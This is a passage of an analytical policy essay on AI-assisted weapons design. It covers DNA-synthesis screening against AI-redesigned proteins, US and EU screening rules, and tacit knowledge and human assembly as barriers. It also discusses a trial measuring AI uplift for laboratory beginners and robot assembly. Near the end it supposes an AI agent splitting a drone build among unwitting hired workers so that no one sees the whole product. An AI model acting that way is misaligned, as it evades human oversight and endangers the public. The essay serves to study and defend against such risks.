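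Making the toxins to test them would have been reckless, so another team tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) say the results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software. That is reassuring, though harmless proteins are an imperfect substitute for toxins.

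In the 2026 paper, researchers tested how short a piece of a redesigned protein's DNA the software could recognise. They cut 5,505 redesigned sequences and about 1,000 harmless ones into pieces on a computer, then ran the pieces through the same four programs. Two of the programs worked well with pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

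These results probably overstate how well the software works, because the researchers used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four programs had already recognised whole. The test therefore provides little evidence about the designs that most of the programs had missed. Wittmann and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of screening would miss a working protein that hardly resembles known ones, though they think current design tools are largely incapable of producing one.

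### From toxic molecules to new proteins

The best-known demonstration of dangerous AI design involved toxic molecules, not DNA. In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described how researchers at a small American drug company set their molecule-design software to search for poisons instead of medicines. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some value, but nobody made or tested the new molecules.

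DNA screening would not have stopped anyone from making those molecules, because chemists make them from other chemicals, not DNA. The exercise showed how quickly software could produce candidates, but it did not show how many would work or how hard they would be to make.

AI systems have since designed proteins that work in the laboratory, and general-purpose models can now do part of the design work. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes its models designing new proteins through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

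*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) explains that proteins designed to bind to a virus could help detect it or treat the disease. OpenAI's result is therefore not evidence that a model can design a weapon. But it is better evidence of design ability than the 2022 list, because somebody made and tested the proteins.

A success rate of 11% means testing about nine designs, on average, to find one that works. Each design normally needs its own DNA, which gives suppliers several chances to notice a dangerous project. If the software has a probability d of flagging each design, the chance that it flags at least one of n designs is

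1 − (1 − d)^n

If d is only 30% and there are nine designs, the chance of catching at least one is 96%. This is too optimistic because the formula assumes the software's mistakes are independent. Designs for the same purpose will often resemble one another, so a program that misses the first may well miss the rest. If the orders went to different suppliers, the suppliers would also have to share their screening results. Even so, a designer who needs many attempts is easier to catch than one who succeeds the first time, and better AI will reduce the number of attempts needed.

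A more lasting solution would be software that predicts what a protein does, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry rule out most possible sequences, leaving patterns that a model can learn. It recommends starting with toxins, which are simpler than the many interacting parts of a pathogen. Work has begun, but according to Wittmann and colleagues, no such system was ready for suppliers to use as of July 2026.

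Developers of design tools could help by marking their output. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to identify designs from participating tools, but could infer very little from a missing one, since natural proteins and designs from other tools wouldn't have it.

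*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free automated screening system, predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that AI protein design will gradually weaken it. That seems about right for software that detects dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. The 2025 update delayed this weakening, but nobody knows for how long.

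### Who has to screen

No US law yet requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides using a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Grant holders who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.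 One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Screening remains voluntary for sales to private laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that wants university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that the policy's own preamble describes as a problem that responsible firms have to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

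The policy also covers benchtop machines, which would otherwise let a laboratory make DNA without any supplier seeing the design. New machines must not run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that this leaves out machines already in laboratories, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science magazine's reporting, includes both comments.

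Congress could extend the screening duty to every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in January, and the House has its own bill. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then, and NTI is already aiming for a combined bill in the next Congress.

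The industry mostly wants such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Both groups would benefit from the law, though that doesn't make it a bad proposal. The manufacturers would benefit commercially because their less careful competitors would face the same costs, and the AI companies would gain a second line of defence that someone else pays for.

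The European Union has no general requirement to screen DNA orders. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *European biotech act*). The proposal describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent" (document held by the Council of the EU). It would control a list of sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*), so a binding rule still looks some way off.

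Britain's October 2024 screening guidance asks suppliers to check orders and customers but doesn't require them to. American rules may influence European suppliers sooner than European rules do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. A company with no American customers wouldn't have this incentive.

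### Judging a scientist's purpose

A supplier can learn from screening what a customer ordered and where they work, but not what they intend. For example, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application in which apparently civilian scientists proposed to make a virus more dangerous at a military institute.

The scientists may have had an innocent reason, since virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn which natural mutations to watch for, and armies need vaccines for their troops. But a weapons programme might want the same altered virus and could submit the same application. Even after investigating, Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

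A DNA supplier would have had even less information. Its software might have flagged the sequence, but its staff would have found a real institute with virologists and a plausible research purpose. Interviewing the scientists might not have revealed the work's true purpose either, since they could have been as mistaken about it as most of Biopreparat's researchers were.

For the most dangerous work, it therefore makes more sense to ask what the finished virus could do and who would supervise the laboratory than to guess at motives. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU lawmakers, has proposed something similar. Its opinion on the Biotech Act recommends licensing the users who may receive products of concern, much as governments control the ingredients of illegal drugs (EESC, 2026). A public authority would then make the judgement instead of a company that wants the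 sale. This would help with a careless university or a private group, but a government that wanted the weapon would license its own institute.

### What a machine shop could copy

Customer checks are the part of DNA-order screening that is easiest to apply to machined parts, because they don't depend on recognising the design. A firm that makes metal parts could also keep records for eight years and report suspicious orders to the authorities, as approved DNA suppliers will have to. The records would help an investigator trace a weapon's parts to a single buyer.

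Shared lists would also help, but only for parts with a recognisable harmful use, such as gun frames. NIST will maintain one list of dangerous sequences for American DNA suppliers, so each company doesn't have to compile its own. Publishing every detail of such a system would help people who intend harm. Monrad and colleagues want buyers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through, and Wittmann and colleagues release their test sequences only to people who apply for access. A library of gun parts would need similar protection, since it would otherwise give those people a convenient collection of designs.

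The most useful lesson is probably that checks need repeated testing. Researchers attacked suppliers' screening software with current AI tools and found a serious gap, which the developers had a chance to fix before the results became public. NIST will test screening services and suppliers by posing as an adversary. Testers could do the same with the detectors that printer makers may have to install. They would need new gun designs from each generation of AI models, because a detector that passed in 2026 might do badly two years later.

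Other features of DNA screening don't carry over. Making long, accurate DNA takes specialised equipment, so relatively few companies sell it and a government can set standards for most of the market. Metalworking shops are common, and many have never dealt with an export official. Benchtop machines may eventually make DNA production more widespread too, which is a good reason to build the checks into them while they are still fairly rare.

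DNA sequences are also much easier to compare than shape files. Every order uses the same four letters, and software can work out which protein a sequence encodes. A shape file has no such code, so software can rarely work out what a part is for. An order for a toxin gene is suspicious by itself because few customers have a good reason to place one, whereas millions of people have a good reason to want a drone's motor mount.

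DNA-order screening is a reasonable model for checking gun frames, conversion devices and some specialised missile parts, but a poor one for most parts of a small attack drone. It doesn't work as a model for guidance software, because a user can copy the software onto a flight computer without ordering anything.

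## Does the need for human assembly stop dangerous designs?

A user can copy guidance software without ordering anything, but somebody still has to build or buy the vehicle that carries it. Some argue that physical work is already a practical barrier, because an AI system produces only information. Others want a rule requiring a person to carry out or approve the last step. The barrier could exist without such a rule, which could be useful even if building were easy.

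Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint on weapons developers "for now". Bajema and Zarka (2025) make a similar argument about weapons of mass destruction in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study sponsored by a US defence agency. They spent a year questioning experts about the next five to ten years. They conclude that many physical obstacles remain, and that AI will make nuclear programmes more efficient rather than open them to new groups. They also warn that 3D printers and gene-editing tools could make it easier to turn a digital design into an object. Their evidence is mostly expert opinion, because there are few real cases to study.

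The closest existing rules on human approval are narrower than a rule on assembling weapons would be. Anthropic's rules on human supervision apply when Claude controls hardware that could hurt someone. The human approval that governments discussed in the Geneva talks would control how armies use a weapon, not how anyone builds it.

### Skill that documents don't carry

The best-known academic case for the barrier is about nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that people can't fully put into words. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner ride one straight away. Much laboratory and workshop skill is also tacit, so people have to learn it from someone who has it or by making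 mistakes.

Mackenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and from the history of how the bomb spread. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. American officials said that Pakistan later received a proven Chinese design and needed several years to master part of it.

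Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb for roughly fifteen years, bought much of its equipment from Western companies and collected the published research, but it still had no bomb by 1991. The weapon it planned was so unstable that one inspector said he wouldn't want to be around if it fell off a desk. MacKenzie attributes Iraq's failure to build a bomb largely to a shortage of skilled people.

MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that these histories are less clear-cut than they look. Most of the programmes had to produce their own nuclear material, which takes years however skilled the designers are, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience. A newcomer can learn some of the skills in the civilian nuclear industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi also couldn't rule out that a group willing to take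 short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, describes the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its staff had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, but their first two tests failed. One left the test tower standing. A lack of material doesn't explain these failures. However, the staff had deliberately chosen new designs, so the failures don't show that they would have been unable to copy an old one.

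Dennis thinks a lack of hands-on skill probably wouldn't stop a secret weapons programme. It would cause more early failures, raise costs and slow the programme down, which would give other governments time to notice and respond. This claim is more modest than the claim that the need for physical work keeps people from getting weapons, and it fits the evidence better.

Skills also become easier to buy. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does most of the job.

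Design is only part of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb in the 1960s using only unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but never had to build it. An AI system that could do the same would remove an obstacle that a few trained physicists could already overcome.

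### A trial with laboratory beginners

A language model might pass on more of a skilled worker's knowledge than a blueprint does, because it can answer questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who work mostly at the American research organisation Active Site, tested this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

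The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants first had four hours of training in using language models. After that nobody taught them any biology, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The main outcome was the number of people who finished the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

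That result gives an uplift ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues define it, of about 0.8, so AI appeared to make people do slightly worse. But so few people finished that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have helped a fair amount or not at all, but the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a threshold for concern looks very unlikely for those models and users.

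AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This probably fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since a video can show how a skilled person moves.

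The trial may have made building look easier than it is. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a beginner outside the trial would have to find and pay for. Participants also did the steps as separate tasks rather than as one continuous project.

Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it is now. The models are more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% to finish with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that AI did not have a huge effect in 2025, but it could easily have missed a smaller one, and it did not measure how much a beginner would gain from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

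Computer-based studies can't settle this either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave beginners written questions, multiple-choice tests and coding tasks. These tasks can show whether AI helps people plan an experiment, but not whether they could carry it out.

### How risk can grow behind an unchanged barrier

Even if AI gave no help at all with physical work, it could still make weapons more common. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group has a 10% chance of getting a sound design. If it gets one, it has a 5% chance of building the weapon. Its overall chance is

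success = d × b = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

where d is the chance of a sound design and b is the chance of building it. Now suppose an AI system raises d to 80% and b stays at 5%. The overall chance becomes 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%, which is eight times as high. Out of 1,000 such groups, 40 would succeed instead of 5.

The barrier still stops 95% of the groups that have a sound design, but eight times as many groups now reach it, so eight times as many get past it. To bring the risk back down to 0.5%, governments would have to make building hard enough to cut b from 5% to about 0.6%.

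The real increase could be smaller, because people who need AI to design a weapon are probably worse at building one. It could also be larger if AI helps people build the weapon as well. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. If the same held for building a weapon, b, the chance of building it successfully, would rise to 7% and the overall chance to 5.6%, about eleven times the original.

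The eightfold figure also depends on how hard the design was without AI. A group with a 70% chance of a sound design gains little when AI raises it to 80%. This is roughly the position of a state nuclear programme with good physicists but no enriched uranium. A small group that can buy drones but can't write guidance software is closer to the invented example.

### What a person at the last step can and can't stop

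Requiring a person to do the last step is most useful against an AI system acting on its own. An agent with permission to spend money could order every part of a drone, but somebody would still have to assemble them. If that person had to know what the finished object was for, they could refuse.

A rule requiring human assembly fails if the people doing the work don't know what they are building. During the Second World War, most of the workers at the American uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. An AI agent could similarly hire one person to fit motors and another to install circuit boards, and neither would have much reason to object. A useful rule would therefore have to require someone to understand the whole product, which is harder than requiring a person to assemble it.

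The need for human assembly also does not stop a person who wants the weapon. The members of the Yemeni rocket cell fired their rocket themselves, and they would have approved every earlier step.

Even an honest assembler may miss a hidden flaw. Someone who fits a circuit board can check that it is the right way round, but not what the code on it will do six months later. Working with a system every day doesn't always reveal its faults. In a chapter on deaths involving computers, MacKenzie describes an English hospital that gave cancer patients too little radiation from 1982 to 1991 because staff were applying a correction that the software had already made. MacKenzie warns that people who believe a computer is completely reliable can make it more dangerous, because they stop looking for mistakes. A person who approves AI designs all day could easily stop looking too.

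Guidance software requires the least assembly. A shop-bought drone comes built or nearly built, and installing new software on compatible hardware can be mostly a matter of copying a file. The user still has to test it in the air, but those flights could look much like a hobbyist's. For an armed drone, getting and attaching an explosive is harder and more dangerous than assembling the drone, so controls at that stage would be more useful than controls on assembly.

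### When an unfinished weapon is already a weapon

If the law treated only finished weapons as weapons, sellers could avoid it by leaving the last few minutes of work to the customer. Some American gun companies tried something similar by selling kits of parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a kit wasn't yet a gun.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this argument for at least some kits. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so, as well as a gun's frame or receiver. In 2022 the federal agency that regulates guns issued a rule applying the Act to kits and unfinished frames, and gun makers and hobbyists sued before the agency could enforce it.

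The court's main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every part of a semi-automatic pistol. A buyer could assemble it in about 20 minutes with common tools. The justices compared it with a starter gun, which the Act treats as a weapon even though someone has to alter it before it can fire a bullet. They also noted that people use words such as "rifle" for an object in pieces.

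The agency decides whether someone can "readily" finish a gun by considering the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether the other parts are available. A raw casting or printed blank doesn't count if it isn't clearly identifiable as an unfinished gun part. The challengers had argued that the agency could never regulate kits or unfinished frames, so the court didn't have to decide where the limit lies for each product, but it said some kits may be too incomplete to count.

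The agency's test is a good model for AI-designed weapons because it measures how much work remains instead of who does it. But it is unclear how the test should treat expertise supplied by AI. Suppose a box of parts once needed a trained gunsmith, but a beginner can now finish it in an hour with advice from a language model. The case for calling the box a gun is now stronger, even though the parts are the same. The court didn't consider AI, and a judge might hesitate to let a product's legal status depend on what current chatbots can do.

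The ruling concerned physical parts that companies sold. A design file isn't an unfinished frame in the ordinary sense, so the ruling doesn't make it a gun. The Gun Control Act is broader for bombs, grenades and many rockets and missiles. It covers some combinations of parts from which a person can readily assemble one, which could include a drone and an explosive sold together. Guidance software sold alone would still be hard to fit into that definition.

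### How much assembly can robots do?

The need for human assembly will become a weaker barrier if robots can do the work. Factories have used robots for decades, but Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most of them repeat narrow tasks, following a fixed program or a remote operator. Such robots suit a factory that makes thousands of identical missiles, but they are much less useful to someone assembling a single unfamiliar design.

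Newer robots use AI models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest such model on 10 November 2026. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot succeeded 96% of the time. The robot prepared parts for assembly rather than assembling them. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted.

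The model's success rate varied widely in other tests. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model failed every attempt at the lid and dustpan tasks.

Small failure rates add up over a long job. A robot with a 96% chance of getting each step right would complete a 20-step assembly without an error only 44% of the time (0.96^20). With fragile parts or explosives, one mistake could end the project. A robot that could notice and repair its own errors would succeed much more often.

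Robots could eventually weaken the argument about tacit knowledge as well. A skilled technician may need years to train a successor, but a robot's learned skill is stored in a file that someone can copy to another robot of the same kind. Parada says that moving a skill to a different kind of robot remains very difficult. If that problem is solved, a skill that one company teaches its robots could spread as quickly as other software.

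For now, the most capable robot models are also easier to control than a human assembler. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to its robotics partners, and it has published a test of whether people can trick a robot's model into harmful actions. 凤凰网 reports that another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for an older model. But a model can refuse only the requests it identifies as harmful, and bolting a motor to a drone's arm would probably look like ordinary drone assembly.

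### What would make the checkpoint stronger?

A second person makes a human checkpoint harder to bypass if that person comes from outside the group seeking the weapon. American nuclear forces require two authorised people for many tasks so that one disloyal or unstable person can't act alone. The same rule would be useless in a cell building a rocket, because all its members want the rocket built. Two honest reviewers also add little protection if neither can see inside what they are reviewing.

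A licensed inspector could look inside an AI-designed weapon. American aviation requires a certified mechanic to approve many repairs before an aircraft flies again, and a mechanic who approves bad work can lose the certificate. A weapons inspector would need the design records, the test results and the exact software that engineers installed. Military verification has similar requirements. Inspection would suit arms factories and government laboratories, but someone building a weapon in secret won't invite an inspector, so the checkpoint for that person has to be something they need to build the weapon.

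Control of key materials can be a barrier to building dangerous designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe control over nuclear material as the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and it works regardless of who produced the design. The motors and batteries in small drones are much harder to control than enriched uranium, but explosives come closer. American law generally requires a licence or permit to buy explosives, so a seller has a reason to check a buyer who would attract no attention at a drone shop. Some people make or steal explosives, so this requirement would delay determined groups more than it would stop them. Export controls on specialised materials and machine tools create a similar barrier to building missiles.

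Records make it easier to find whoever got past the other checks. Thousands of American police agencies use serial numbers and sales records to trace guns from crimes. The government told the Supreme Court that tracing was "almost entirely futile" for guns built from kits that had neither. The number of untraceable guns that police reported rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021. A firm that assembles AI-designed weapons could record who approved the design, which software version it installed and who received the finished product.

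Physical work also leaves unintended evidence. South Africa's secret nuclear programme was small and took some of the short cuts that MacKenzie and Spinardi worry about, but American intelligence knew about it and could follow it in reasonable detail. Building, testing and buying materials gave outsiders something to watch. A few people in a garage with a shop-bought drone and a copied program would leave much less evidence.
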